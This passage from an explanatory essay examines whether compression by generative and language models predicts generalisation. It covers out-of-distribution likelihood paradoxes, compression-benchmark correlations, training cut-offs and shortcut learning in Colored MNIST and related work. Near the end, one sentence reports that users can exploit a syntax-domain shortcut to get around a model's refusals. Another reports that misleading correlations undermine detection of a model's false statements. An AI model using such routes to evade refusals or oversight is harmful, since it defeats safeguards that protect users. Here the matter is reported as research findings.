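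Entropy is probably only part of the explanation. If the photographs in CIFAR-10 never look like cropped house numbers, a perfect model of them would give a house number zero probability and therefore an infinitely long code. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem accept that imperfect models may be part of the problem. The models seem to have learned more about how smooth and colourful small pictures tend to be than about what the pictures show.

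### Correcting for simplicity

Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, measured how strongly the length of these codes depends on the simplicity of the image. They compressed images from a dozen datasets with ordinary compressors such as PNG and compared the file sizes with the probabilities that models trained on CIFAR-10 assigned to the images. The correlation between file size and log probability was below −0.9. In a controlled test, they averaged random noise over larger and larger blocks until each image was a single colour, and the model's code got shorter at every step.

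Their correction subtracts the length $L(x)$ that a general-purpose image compressor needs for the same image:

$$S(x)=-\log_2 M(x)-L(x).$$

A high score means that the trained model does badly compared with a program that has no special knowledge of its training data. Because the general compressor implies a model $R$ of its own, the average score on any source $Q$ is

$$D(Q\,\|\,M)-D(Q\,\|\,R),$$

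and, as Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out, the entropy has cancelled.

Serrà and colleagues measured how often the score was higher for a random foreign image than for a random CIFAR-10 image, where guessing would give 0.5. With Glow's code length alone, the result for house numbers was 0.083, meaning that the house-number image got the shorter code about 92% of the time. The corrected score raised the result to 0.950. It worked much less well on CIFAR-100, a set of similar photographs in other categories, where it reached 0.736 with Glow and 0.535 with another model, PixelCNN++. Part of that 0.736 reflects the difference between training images and new ones, since unseen CIFAR-10 images scored 0.618 with Glow.

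Another approach treats an unusually short code as a warning sign. The source from the first section emits A with probability 3/4 and B with probability 1/4. A string of 1,000 letters from it typically has a log loss within a few dozen bits of 811. The most probable single string is 1,000 As, with a log loss of only 415 bits, but that string practically never occurs. Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues (2019) used this idea in *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* to build a test that flags inputs whose log loss is unusually high or low. The test detected the foreign images in several of the difficult cases. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem object that foreign data could have the usual code length by coincidence, if lower entropy offset a higher KL divergence.

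Later image models have the same problem. *Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (2023) found that an image's simplicity strongly affects the scores of diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, and proposed a similar correction. *A Geometric Explanation of the Likelihood OOD Detection Paradox* (2024) argues that simple images fall in regions with high probability density that are so thin they contain almost no total probability. Its detector therefore treats an image as similar to the training data only if the density is high and the region is reasonably large. *Resultant* (2024) notes that simplicity can't explain failures between datasets of similar complexity, and considers the underlying cause unresolved.

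### When transfer works

Whether a model has transferred to a new kind of data depends on what it is compared with. Llama-2-7B shrinks every set of recordings that Long and colleagues tried, even 24-bit music, which it reduces by 7%. It seldom compresses them better than FLAC does, and never better than a Transformer trained on sound. Engineers also built knowledge of audio into FLAC and of images into PNG, so a text model that outperforms them has to find equivalent regularities in a few thousand bytes of context.

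In the successful cases, the new data had local regularities that also occurred in training, as with new voices, new photographs or the smooth surfaces of house numbers. The model also either gave those regularities high probability from the start or spread its probabilities widely enough to learn them from the context. Small Transformers trained only on Wikipedia met neither condition on speech. Greater size appears to help with the second condition, judging by Chinchilla's results on random bytes, but no experiment here varied size and the variety of training data separately. Several current models also train on images and sound, so repeating the Chinchilla test with them would no longer involve kinds of data absent from training.

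Compressing unfamiliar data well is weak evidence that a model understands it, because most of the bits in a picture or a recording encode fine local detail. Glow's code for house numbers was only 16% longer than that of a model trained on them, though nothing in Glow's training had involved reading digits. These experiments also don't include a case like the colour rule, where a cue that was reliable in training indicates the wrong answer at test. The new data either shared the regularities of the training data or lacked them. Both situations are easier for a model that adapts from context than one in which its strongest cue has reversed and it receives no corrected labels.

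## Scoring language models by how well they compress new text

Hutter's claim that better compression takes more intelligence became easier to test once many organisations had published language models. Anyone can compute the code length each model gives the same text and compare it with the model's scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks. This code length leaves out the size of the model's weights, so it measures log loss rather than the total size used to score Hutter Prize entries.

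### Thirty-one models near one line

Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2024) ran the best-known test of this kind in *Compression Represents Intelligence Linearly*, using 31 public models with 1.3 to 72 billion parameters. They collected roughly 100 million characters each of web pages, Python code and mathematics papers, choosing the newest text available in autumn 2023. They compared each model's code lengths on this text with its scores on twelve benchmarks: five for knowledge and common sense, three for programming and four for mathematics. Every model had 1,900 tokens of context.

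Huang and colleagues found an overall correlation of −0.93 between the models' bits per character and their scores. A correlation of −1 would mean that all the models lie exactly on a straight line, with scores rising as codes get shorter. The correlation was −0.935 for knowledge, −0.937 for programming and −0.953 for mathematics. In their knowledge results, a model that uses 0.01 fewer bits per character tends to score about 1.4 points higher, and models typically fall about two points from the line.

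The correlation between benchmark scores and code lengths depends on how well the text matches the task. It was much weaker between mathematics scores and code lengths for web pages, and between knowledge scores and code lengths for programs. For MMLU, a large collection of exam questions, replacing the web pages with textbooks strengthened the correlation from −0.890 to −0.930.

The result also depends on how one runs the benchmarks. Huang and colleagues gave the models each MMLU question without its answer options, then picked the option to which the model gave the highest probability. In the usual format, which lists the options, Yi-6B's score rose from 45.8 to 64.0 while Llama-1-7B's fell from 43.1 to 35.0, and the correlation was much weaker. The researchers suspect that some models had overfitted to multiple-choice tests. They also left Alibaba's three Qwen models out of the mathematics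 fit, because a check for memorised text suggested that the training data had included benchmark problems. The figure of −0.953 therefore describes only the models that passed the check.

### What the line can show

Much of the correlation comes from size. Larger models usually compress text better and also answer more questions correctly. In the table for knowledge, the correlation is −0.935 over all 19 models, −0.81 over the seven models with 6 or 7 billion parameters, and only −0.31 over the six in the largest size class. Any correlation weakens when the range is narrow, and those six models all score between 61.0 and 63.2, so this doesn't refute the claim. But it suggests that code length is better at separating weak models from strong ones than at ranking close competitors. For example, Llama-2-13B compresses better than Mistral-7B (0.581 bits per character versus 0.605) but scores lower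 (55.7 versus 57.1).

Size is only part of the explanation. Meta made CodeLlama-7B by training Llama-2-7B further on code. Its code length for Python fell from 0.354 to 0.268 bits per character, and its average programming score rose from 13.8 to 32.7. This comparison is closer to an experiment, but the extra training could have improved both figures separately.

*Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) offers more controlled support. It compares models of several sizes, trained with different ways of stretching limited data. When task results are plotted against log loss on held-out text, all the runs fall on a single curve. For tasks too hard for small models, the paper uses the log loss of the correct answer instead of accuracy, so that part of the result relates one log loss to another.

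These studies compare networks trained to predict large collections of similar text, and the benchmarks mostly draw on knowledge found in such text. For such networks, log loss is easy to measure and a fairly good guide to ability. But this finding, like the earlier correlation for GPT-2, doesn't show what happens when a common cue reverses.

### Before and after the cut-off

A model's training data end at some date, its cut-off, so one can measure how its code length changes on later text. Li, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Large Language Models for Generalization and Robustness via Data Compression*, did this with 14 models and text from 83 months, January 2017 to November 2023. They followed 500 Wikipedia articles through their monthly versions, and added BBC front-page news, code from 75 GitHub projects and scientific papers. (They also tried images and sound, which all the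 language models enlarged.)

Few developers had published exact training cut-off dates, so Li and colleagues treated 2017–2022 as the training period and 2023 as the test period. The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original, first for the training period and then for 2023.

| Compressor | Wikipedia | BBC news | Code | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 7.42 → 7.75 | 8.13 → 8.53 | 4.16 → 4.45 | 9.28 → 9.19 |
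| LLaMA-65B | 3.57 → 4.67 | 7.24 → 7.99 | 3.30 → 3.76 | 8.39 → 8.38 |
| Llama-2-70B | 3.37 → 4.00 | 6.66 → 7.37 | 3.50 → 3.77 | 8.30 → 8.24 |
| Mistral-7B | 7.53 → 7.64 | 7.43 → 7.83 | 3.95 → 4.04 | 8.46 → 8.37 |
| CodeLlama-7B | 9.40 → 9.37 | 9.34 → 9.57 | 2.99 → 3.48 | 10.07 → 9.89 |
| gzip | 37.78 → 37.66 | 36.49 → 37.29 | 17.94 → 16.21 | 33.07 → 33.00 |

LLaMA-65B's compression worsened most on Wikipedia, where its compressed text grew by 31%. On news, the compressed text grew by between 10% and 11% for both LLaMA-65B and Llama-2-70B. On code, the specialist model CodeLlama worsened most, with growth of 16%. None of the models got worse on papers, perhaps because scientific writing changes little from year to year.

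Gzip has no training data to go out of date, so its row shows how much of the models' loss comes from the text itself. The 2023 news was about 2% harder for gzip to compress, so a little of the models' loss on news has nothing to do with the cut-off. The 2023 code was easier for gzip, so the models' figures for code probably understate their loss. The timing also points to the cut-off as a cause. LLaMA's training text came mostly from 2017 to 2020, and Llama-2's continued to September 2022. On BBC news the two performed about equally until early 2020. LLaMA then got worse quickly, while Llama-2 held steady until its own cut-off.

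LLaMA-65B's large loss on Wikipedia probably reflects memorisation. Its codes for the 2023 articles are still 40% shorter than LLaMA-7B's, but its codes for 2023 news are only 6% shorter. Better prediction of English in general should have helped with both. The 2023 articles presumably still contained many sentences from earlier years, so LLaMA-65B had probably memorised some of the text from the test period too.

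### Memorised text and fresh text

A model that has memorised a passage gives each next word a probability close to 1, so the passage takes almost no bits to encode. If a model normally compresses text to 8% of its original size but has memorised a tenth of the test text, its score improves to about 7.2%. That improvement can be larger than the one from doubling the number of parameters, but it isn't evidence of how well the model would compress other text.

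Comparing famous books with recent news shows the effect of memorisation. *Investigating the Fundamental Limit* (2026) used Llama-3 to compress well-known literature about 20.5-fold, but news from December 2025, after the model was trained, only 10.7-fold. The literature therefore took about 0.39 bits per character, below the lower limit of 0.6 that Shannon estimated for a human reader. Novels and news also differ in other ways, so memorisation may not account for the whole gap. The model still compressed the news 3.5 times as well as the conventional compressor zstd.

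Tacconelli (2026) made a similar check on Nacrith, a compressor built around SmolLM2, a 135-million-parameter language model. The test document was a British government report on deprivation from October 2025, a year newer than the model. Nacrith compressed the report to 0.723 bits per byte and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* to 0.918, although the novel was almost certainly in the training data. Tacconelli concludes that memorisation is not the main reason for the program's good results.

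That conclusion is plausible, but the raw comparison is weak evidence for it, because the report is easier to compress. The compressor cmix, which learns only from the file, also did better on the report, at 1.148 bits per byte against 1.635 for *Alice*. Nacrith's code was 44% shorter than cmix's for *Alice* and 37% shorter for the report. Nacrith therefore kept most of its advantage on new text, though cmix had twice as much text to learn from in the report. Nacrith's score also doesn't measure the language model alone, because Nacrith builds a table of token sequences from the document as it reads. In a test on *Alice*, this table reduced the code from 1.341 to 0.940 bits per byte.

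A single document can be unusually easy or hard to compress, so regular tests on many kinds of new text are more reliable. Uncheatable Eval has offered such tests since May 2024 (*Uncheatable Eval release*, 2024). *Uncheatable Eval* (Tan, Li and Shen, 2026) reports results for 80 models on 7,000 samples from July 2026, in 14 categories that include fiction, news, encyclopaedia articles, papers and code. Google's Gemma-4-31B had the lowest average compressed size, at 6.00% of the original, with a range from 3.16% for C++ programs to 9.17% for English fiction.

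In this test, compression improved smoothly with model size, following a power law plus a constant that size alone does not reduce. Tan and colleagues also found that better compression, especially of technical text, was strongly associated with higher MMLU scores. The ranking of models can depend on text length. On scientific papers, the recurrent model RWKV7-G1J-7.2B compressed the second kilobyte slightly better than Qwen3-8B but was clearly behind after 16 kilobytes, because Qwen3 gained more from the additional context.

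Tan and colleagues note that a recent publication date does not by itself make a test set clean. A new document can quote or copy old ones, for instance. The project's website is less careful and describes leakage as impossible because the text is so recent.

Even clean new text differs only mildly from the training data. This week's news covers new events, but in the same language and house style as last year's. In the month-by-month test, moving to 2023 text lengthened LLaMA-7B's codes by 4% to 7% on Wikipedia, news and source code. Such tests, like Gwern's proposal to score models on future Wikipedia edits, are good at exposing memorisation, but they don't measure how well a model would compress text from an unfamiliar kind of source.

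### Other languages and scrambled English

Haddadi and Teahan (2026), in *Comparing Text Compression Capabilities of Large Language Models with Traditional Compression Algorithms*, tested text further from the usual training data. They compressed about 100 megabytes of text in each of eight languages with Llama-3.2-1B, a small model from Meta, and with several conventional programs. The model's output was on average 23% larger than the best conventional program's on English files and 85% larger on files in the other languages. The model did worst on a collection of simple Hindi stories, where its output was more than three and a half times as large.

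They also made two altered versions of enwik8, one with the words rearranged, which leaves real words in meaningless sentences, and one with each letter replaced by a different one. The table gives compressed sizes as percentages of the original.

| Compressor | enwik8 | Words rearranged | Letters replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 28.0 | 35.2 | 63.4 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, fine-tuned on the file | 28.2 | 33.5 | 60.3 |
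| lzma | 24.8 | 28.4 | 24.8 |

The letter replacement is the more revealing test. A key for 26 letters takes only about 88 bits, so an ideal compressor would need hardly any more space for the altered file. The conventional program lzma looks for repeated strings, which survive the replacement, so its compressed size did not change. The language model's output more than doubled in size because what it had learned about English words no longer applied. The model evidently did not learn this short change to the rules quickly, as Solomonoff induction would.

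These percentages exaggerate the model's weakness as a predictor. To save time, Haddadi and Teahan recorded the rank of each correct token in the model's list of guesses and compressed the ranks with BZip2, instead of using arithmetic coding. Ranks omit the probabilities the model assigned, so the results don't measure its log loss. The correct token was among the model's top 15 guesses 30.5% of the time in Chinese and only 17.0% in Farsi, yet the Chinese file compressed worse. The study also used only one small model, with its weights rounded to four bits.

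They expect their findings to hold for other language models, since English dominates the training data. Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)*, as it stood in late November 2026, suggests that this varies a great deal:

| Model | Average | Mathematics papers | English Wikipedia | Other Wikipedias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-4-31B | 6.29 | 6.31 | 6.93 | 6.18 |
| Gemma-4-E2B | 7.83 | 8.00 | 8.27 | 7.90 |
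| Falcon3-7B | 7.88 | 6.91 | 8.59 | 12.33 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B | 8.72 | 8.34 | 9.09 | 13.08 |

Models can be compared directly within a column but not across columns, because some scripts use more bytes per character. Gemma-4-E2B and Falcon3-7B have almost the same average, but Falcon3 needs 14% fewer bits than Gemma for mathematics papers and 56% more for Wikipedia articles in languages other than English. Their similar rates on English Wikipedia would not have revealed either difference.

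### Equal code lengths, unequal results

Models can also compress the same text almost equally well and differ in what they can do. In Huang and colleagues' programming table, StarCoderBase and Qwen-72B compress Python code to 0.255 and 0.256 bits per character, but their average scores are 33.8 and 44.7. *Is Compression Really Linear with Code Intelligence?* (2025) questions whether a relation found for ordinary language should carry over to programs, given their strict syntax and formal structure.

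Such gaps arise partly because a multiple-choice score depends only on which answer gets the highest probability. Suppose a model needs 10 bits to encode the right answer to a question and 11 bits for the most probable wrong one. After more training, it needs 12 bits for the right answer and 15 for the wrong one. Its log loss on the right answer has got worse, but that answer is now eight times as probable as the wrong one, instead of twice as probable.

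*Diffusion Language Models are Super Data Learners* (2025) found that when ordinary language models began to overfit, their log loss on held-out text rose. Their benchmark scores often kept improving, though, because the gap in log loss between right and wrong answers continued to widen.

The choice of test text also matters. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (2025) compared collections of training text and found that measuring log loss on a different held-out text could reverse which collection appeared better. It also reports that models with the same log loss tend to have similar task results, though the relation is "far from absolute".

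*The Coverage Principle* (2025) proposes a different measure, coverage, which is the probability a model gives to high-quality answers. If a model produces a correct proof once in a hundred attempts, 300 attempts will include at least one about 95% of the time, and a proof checker can pick it out. Log loss averages over every token, including many that don't affect whether the proof is correct. The paper also shows that training a model to predict the next token tends to improve coverage, and does so faster than it improves log loss, so it doesn't reject compression as a training objective.

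Some of the disagreement between compression and benchmark scores comes from the benchmarks. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) found that models ranked differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings agreed much better once every model had practised the task. A model can therefore score lower on a benchmark than its log loss predicts because it is unfamiliar with the test format, even if its log loss is a fair measure of what it learned.

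### Training that lengthens the code

Compression and accuracy differ most after post-training, the stage in which developers turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant. If 60% of writers on the web answer a question correctly and 40% answer it wrongly, a model that matches these frequencies has an average log loss of 0.97 bits on their answers, but it is wrong 40% of the time when it samples from its own probabilities. A model that gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 is almost always right, but its average log loss on the same answers is 2.67 bits.

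*Predicting vs. Acting* (Li, Shi and colleagues, 2024) measured how well language models predict text after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which rewards answers that people prefer. It compared RLHF versions of Llama 2 and OLMo with their base models on nine collections of text, including papers and news newer than the models. The RLHF versions predicted the text consistently worse, even when it consisted of conversations with assistants. Further training on each kind of text did not close the gap.

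Their explanation is that an assistant plans long answers by concentrating its probability on a few phrases. When they drew 100 answers to the same prompt, the most common ten-token sequence appeared in about 60 of them on average. On its own output, an RLHF model gave its most probable next token an average probability of nearly 0.9, compared with less than 0.7 for a base model. Such a model predicts its own text very well but is less good at predicting text written by people.

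RLHF can worsen a model's compression only slightly. In *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025), it improved GPT-J's rewards on the most difficult film-review prompts from −2.67 to −1.51, while perplexity rose from 21.58 to 22.13, an increase of less than 0.04 bits per token. *The Reasoning Boundary Paradox* (2025) found a related effect: training on problems with checkable answers made the base model's original solutions less probable, whether they were right or wrong.

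Defenders of compression as a measure reply that only base models should be compared. Huang and colleagues tested only base models, arguing that a fine-tuned model is no longer meant to predict arbitrary text and that models acquire most of their ability before post-training. Uncheatable Eval does the same. The reply has some merit, because post-training deliberately moves a model away from the distribution of ordinary text, so a longer code for that text is not evidence that the model has lost ability.

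*Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity* (2026) supports the idea that post-training mainly makes existing ability easier to reach. It measured how many bits of additional program a model needs to reach a given score. Post-training raised the model SmolLM3's mathematics score from 58.4% to 82.8% and greatly reduced the bits needed for strong performance. But reaching the highest scores from the base model took billions of bits, so a lot of information was missing from that model or hard to use.

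Exceptions also occur when only base models are compared. *Weight Decay Improves Language Model Plasticity* (2026) trained versions of the base model OLMo-2-1B that differed only in weight decay, a setting that pulls the weights towards zero. The version with the lowest log loss on held-out text (2.609), and therefore the shortest code length, did noticeably worse on reasoning tasks after fine-tuning than versions with losses of 2.621 and 2.706.

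## Shortcuts that compress the training data and fail on changed data

The calculation with coloured objects used invented numbers, but researchers have built real image sets with the same design and trained networks on them. The best-known experiments, from 2019 and 2020, used small networks and are now dated, but papers on large language models still cite them. In this literature, a shortcut is a cue that predicts the outcome in the training data for reasons that may not hold in other data.

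### Red and green digits

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, made a dataset called Colored MNIST from the usual handwritten digits. A network has to predict a label of 0 or 1 for each picture. They generated the data in three steps:

1. Give each picture a provisional label, 0 for the digits 0 to 4 and 1 for the digits 5 to 9.
2. Flip that label with a probability of 25%. The result is the final label.
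3. Colour the picture red if the final label is 1 and green if it is 0, then swap the colour with a probability that depends on the environment, meaning the conditions under which a batch of data arises.

The probability that the colour was swapped was 20% in one training environment, 10% in the other and 90% at test. Colour therefore matches the label 85% of the time in the pooled training data and 10% of the time at test. The digit's shape matches the label 75% of the time in both the training and test data.

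The code lengths below follow from these probabilities, for models that stop learning after training.

| Rule | Bits per label in training | Bits per label at test |
|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.811 | 0.811 |
| Colour | 0.610 | 2.49 |
| Colour and shape combined | 0.511 | 1.99 |

On 50,000 training pictures, the colour rule encodes the labels in about 10,000 fewer bits than the shape rule. The colour rule itself is also much shorter to write down, because it only has to tell red from green, while the shape rule needs a digit recogniser. Both parts of the description length are therefore shorter for the colour rule. The rule that combines colour and shape has the shortest code for the labels, and it follows the colour whenever the two cues point to different labels.

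Real networks did roughly what the code lengths suggest:

| Method | Correct in training | Correct at test |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 87.4% | 17.1% |
| Ordinary training on grey pictures | 73.5% | 73.0% |
| Invariant risk minimisation | 70.8% | 66.9% |

No rule can average more than 85% on new pictures from the training environments, so the ordinary network must have memorised some of the random flips. But memorisation explains little of its failure on the test pictures, because a network that had learned the training source perfectly would have scored 10% on them.

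This is a clear counterexample to the idea that a shorter description of the training labels carries over to changed data, but it doesn't contradict the guarantee for data from the same source. The counterexample depends on the 25% label noise. Without the noise, shape would predict every label, and with enough data the shape rule would have the shortest total code, even counting the code for the digit recogniser.

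### Does a second environment help?

Arjovsky and colleagues argue that researchers discard useful information when they shuffle all their data together. Colour matches the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, while shape predicts it correctly 75% of the time in both. A learner that is given the two environments separately can detect that colour's accuracy varies, which is a reason not to rely on it.

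Code length alone doesn't provide a reason to drop colour. A sender can describe colour's reliability separately for each environment, which takes about 15 more bits but saves about 720 bits over the 50,000 labels. The shorter description keeps colour and records that its reliability varies. Giving one environment more weight doesn't help either, since every weighting leaves colour's reliability between 80% and 90%, well above 75%.

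Now suppose that the training data include a third environment of the same size in which colour matches the label only 10% of the time. If a code has to use the same probabilities everywhere, colour is now right 60% of the time and costs 0.971 bits per label, so shape wins with 0.811. The best combination of the two cues then always sides with shape. But if the code may again use a separate number for each environment, colour alone needs only 0.553 bits. The reply that several environments make the stable rule the shortest description therefore holds only for codes that can't adjust to each environment. (With many environments, a code could also describe how widely colour's reliability varies, and a predictor based on it would start out sceptical of colour in a new one. Two environments at 80% and 90% are too few and too similar for that.)

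Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) rules out the adjustment by looking for a representation of the input for which the same classifier is optimal in every training environment. For log loss, this means that a given value of the representation must imply the same label probabilities in every environment. Shape meets this condition, but colour does not, because a red input has label 1 with a probability of 80% in one environment and 90% in the other.

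Checking this condition exactly is too hard for a neural network, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty. Let $R^e(\Phi)$ be the average log loss of model $\Phi$ in environment $e$. The practical method minimises

$$\sum_e\Big[R^e(\Phi)+\lambda\,\big\|\nabla_{w}R^e(w\cdot\Phi)\big|_{w=1}\big\|^2\Big],$$

where $w$ multiplies the model's output and so makes its predictions bolder or more cautious. The penalty is zero if neither change would lower the loss in any environment. A colour rule with 85% confidence is too bold where colour is right 80% of the time and too cautious where it is right 90% of the time, so it incurs a penalty in both. The weight $\lambda$ was enormous. According to *Fishr* (2021), a paper on a later method, a random search over 50 trials set it to about 91,257. At that weight the formula gives the colour rule a penalty of about 1,370, while the losses themselves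 add up to about 1.

IRM's theoretical guarantee covers only linear models, and the number of environments it requires grows with the number of inputs. A model that reduces 100 inputs to a single number could need 199 environments. Arjovsky and colleagues call this requirement pessimistic because two environments were enough in their experiments. They could not prove the guarantee for nonlinear models.

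Later tests of IRM were less encouraging. *Robust Classification under Class-Dependent Domain Shift* (2020) ran the original code on a different coloured version of MNIST and divided the data into environments in two ways. IRM never did better than ordinary training, although a network given only greyscale images worked perfectly. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) made colour the stable cue and the digit the unstable one. This is the same problem in the abstract, but the practical version of IRM failed most clearly there. Its success on the original dataset therefore probably depended partly on how the network processes shapes and colours.

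### Networks that ignore better evidence

In Colored MNIST, colour is both the simpler cue and the better predictor in training. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) separated these two properties in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. In one of their datasets, each image has a handwritten digit above a photograph. A zero always appears with a car and a one with a truck, so either half is enough to predict the label.

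Four standard image networks reached 100% accuracy using the digit alone. When Shah and colleagues replaced the photographs with randomly chosen ones, the networks' outputs hardly changed. Yet one of the networks could reach 95.4% accuracy when given only the photographs.

The minimum description length principle would choose the digit here, as the networks did. Both halves of the image predict the label, and a program that tells 0 from 1 is shorter than one that tells cars from trucks. If the label was meant to identify the vehicle, the shortest description relies on the wrong half, and no amount of further data from the same source would reveal the error.

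In another experiment, the simplest cue was less accurate than the alternatives. Each example was a list of 50 numbers. One number predicted the label with a single threshold, but was right only 95% of the time, because a tenth of the examples fell in a middle range where it was no better than chance. Each of the other numbers predicted the label perfectly, but this took six thresholds because the two labels alternated over seven bands. Networks trained on all 50 numbers relied only on the simple one and got about 95% of new examples right. When trained without it, they learned the bands and reached 100%.

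A good compressor would avoid this mistake, because encoding the labels with the simple cue takes an average of 0.1 bits per label, or 1,000 bits for 10,000 labels, while describing five more thresholds takes far fewer. The networks' bias toward simplicity was therefore much stronger than code length can justify. The result is evidence against treating ordinary network training as a search for the shortest description, as Sutskever's argument does, but not against short descriptions themselves.

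Shah and colleagues hypothesize that the cues that fail when the data source changes are usually the simple ones, which would explain why networks are so fragile. Their data were artificial, and they defined complexity by the number of thresholds. Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, note that the evidence for such an extreme preference for simple cues came from partly synthetic datasets because nobody had a general definition of a feature. In principle, a stable cue could be simple and a misleading one complicated.

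### Patterns that people can't see

In image recognition, an adversarial example is a picture altered too slightly for people to notice but enough to make a network misclassify it. Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, found evidence for an explanation other than overfitting, which a preference for short descriptions ought to cure.

Ilyas et al. (2019) picked a random class for each CIFAR-10 training photograph. They then altered each photograph slightly until a normally trained network assigned it to that class, and used the class as its label. To a person, the results look like ordinary photographs with mostly wrong labels. A new network trained only on this set classified 63.3% of ordinary test photographs correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for training on the original photographs.

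The alterations might also have made visible features slightly more typical of the new labels. Gabriel Goh measured this effect and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy. A second version of the experiment rules it out as the main cause. In that version, all photographs of one class had the same wrong label, so a network that relied on visible features would give wrong answers on the test set. The new network still got 43.7% right.

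The invisible patterns are therefore real regularities of photographs, and they shorten the code for new labels from the same source as well as for the training labels. *Adversarial Examples and the Deeper Riddle of Induction* (2020) also concludes that these features are more than quirks of one training set. But an opponent can reverse them with a tiny change to the image, and they then do the same damage as colour does in the test environment.

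Ilyas and colleagues also built a training set that contained mainly the features used by a network trained to resist such attacks. Ordinary training on this set produced a network with considerable resistance because the data had changed, even though the learning method had not. Their explanation doesn't cover every case, since Preetum Nakkiran constructed adversarial examples that don't use predictive features. The debate continues, and *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) attributes adversarial examples to the way networks store many features in overlapping sets of neurons.

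### Causes and short descriptions

Some theorists think that compression favours the right rule if one compresses the whole process behind the data, not just the labels. Janzing and Schölkopf (2008), in *Causal inference using the algorithmic Markov condition*, argue that a description from cause to effect is typically simpler than one from effect to cause.

In their example, $x$ is either −1 or 1 with equal probability, and $y$ follows a bell curve of width $\sigma$ centred at $\mu+\lambda x$. If $x$ causes $y$, the description consists of a coin toss and a bell curve that shifts. The reverse description starts with the distribution of $y$, which can have two humps for no apparent reason. It then has to add the probability of $x$ for each $y$:

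$$P(x=1\mid y)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-2\lambda(y-\mu)/\sigma^2}}.$$

Both parts of the reverse description contain $\mu$, $\lambda$ and $\sigma$, so writing them out separately means paying for the same three numbers twice. In the causal direction, the coin toss contains none of them. *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) gives the general claim as an inequality, which holds up to a constant:

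$$K(P_{\text{cause}})+K(P_{\text{effect}\mid\text{cause}})\le K(P_{\text{effect}})+K(P_{\text{cause}\mid\text{effect}}).$$

The inequality rests on the postulate that the distribution of the cause contains no information about the mechanism that turns it into the effect. *Formally Justifying MDL-based Inference of Cause and Effect* (2021) explains why the theory needs this postulate. The shortest description of two observed strings has the same length whichever one comes first, so the strings' complexity alone can't show the causal direction. Kolmogorov complexity is also uncomputable, so any practical method has to use a substitute.

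Colored MNIST is a good test of this reply, because we know how the data arose. The digit influences the label, and the label influences the colour. A causal description therefore has a separate entry for the probability of each colour given the label, and this is the only entry that changes between environments. But someone who had exactly the right causal description would still rely on colour. By Bayes' rule,

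$$P(\text{label}\mid\text{digit, colour})\propto P(\text{label}\mid\text{digit})\,P(\text{colour}\mid\text{label}),$$

and with the training probabilities this is the combined rule from the table, which needs 1.99 bits per label at test.

The advantage of the causal description is that it is easy to repair. Correcting one number shortens the code to 0.40 bits per label, less than in training, because reversing the colour rule predicts the label correctly 90% of the time. A cautious user who knows that colours may change can also drop the colour factor and predict from the digit. Either way, the user needs to know which part of the process has changed, and can't learn this from the training code length.

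Compression might not find the causal direction here. If we reduce each picture to its digit group and its colour, every relation in the chain is a symmetric flip with almost even odds, and the reverse chain takes the same numbers to describe. People also disagree about the causal direction in real image datasets. Arjovsky and colleagues report Schölkopf's view that the digit a writer had in mind causes the pixels, and contrast it with the view that the picture causes the label, because a person looked at the picture before labelling it.

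### More varied data

Colored MNIST supports the earlier reply that broader training data can help. If slightly more than 13% of the training pictures came from the test environment, colour would match the label less than 75% of the time overall, and the best rule using both colour and shape would follow shape when the two disagreed. But this works only if the training data include enough cases in which the shortcut fails, which are easier to include when the shortcut is known. Balancing the data may not be enough, either. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) found that a preference for simplicity can harm some groups even in balanced data with no obvious shortcut, because one group is more complex for the model than another.

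Large language models learn shortcuts even though they train on highly varied data. *Learning the Wrong Lessons* (2025) found that models rely on a correlation between a text's grammatical pattern and its subject area. They perform worse when a familiar pattern appears in a different subject area, and users can exploit this reliance to get around a model's refusals. The paper calls its results for GPT-4o and Llama 4 speculative because it could not confirm that these models had trained on the dataset containing the correlation. It did not test reasoning models, which are now the norm.

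Shortcuts also seem to weaken some of the usual signs that a model is wrong. *When Bias Pretends to Be Truth* (2025) varied the strength of misleading correlations and tested methods for detecting a language model's false statements from its confidence, the consistency of its answers or its internal state. It concludes that such correlations undermine these methods. One would expect this from the code lengths, since a model is most confident when the input contains a cue that was reliable in training.

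The problem has now appeared in agents, which are models that use tools such as search engines to carry out tasks. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026) reports that agents trained by reinforcement learning come to associate superficial cues in a request with a particular tool, and call it whether or not they need it. The paper proposes rewarding tool calls according to whether the task required them, rather than relying on a shorter description to remove the association.

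Language models can help find unknown shortcuts. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads batches of training texts without their labels and proposes surface patterns that the task shouldn't depend on. It writes each pattern as a true-or-false test that later stages can run automatically on any text. Another model then edits texts to test whether a pattern affects a classifier's decision.

### Choosing data by what a model has to learn

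Epiplexity, the measure of learnable structure mentioned earlier, shifts attention from the choice of model to the choice of data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* defines it by adding a time limit to the minimum description length rule. Among all programs $P$ that run within the limit $T$, take the program $P^*$ that minimises

$$|P|+\mathbb E\big[\log_2 1/P(X)\big],$$

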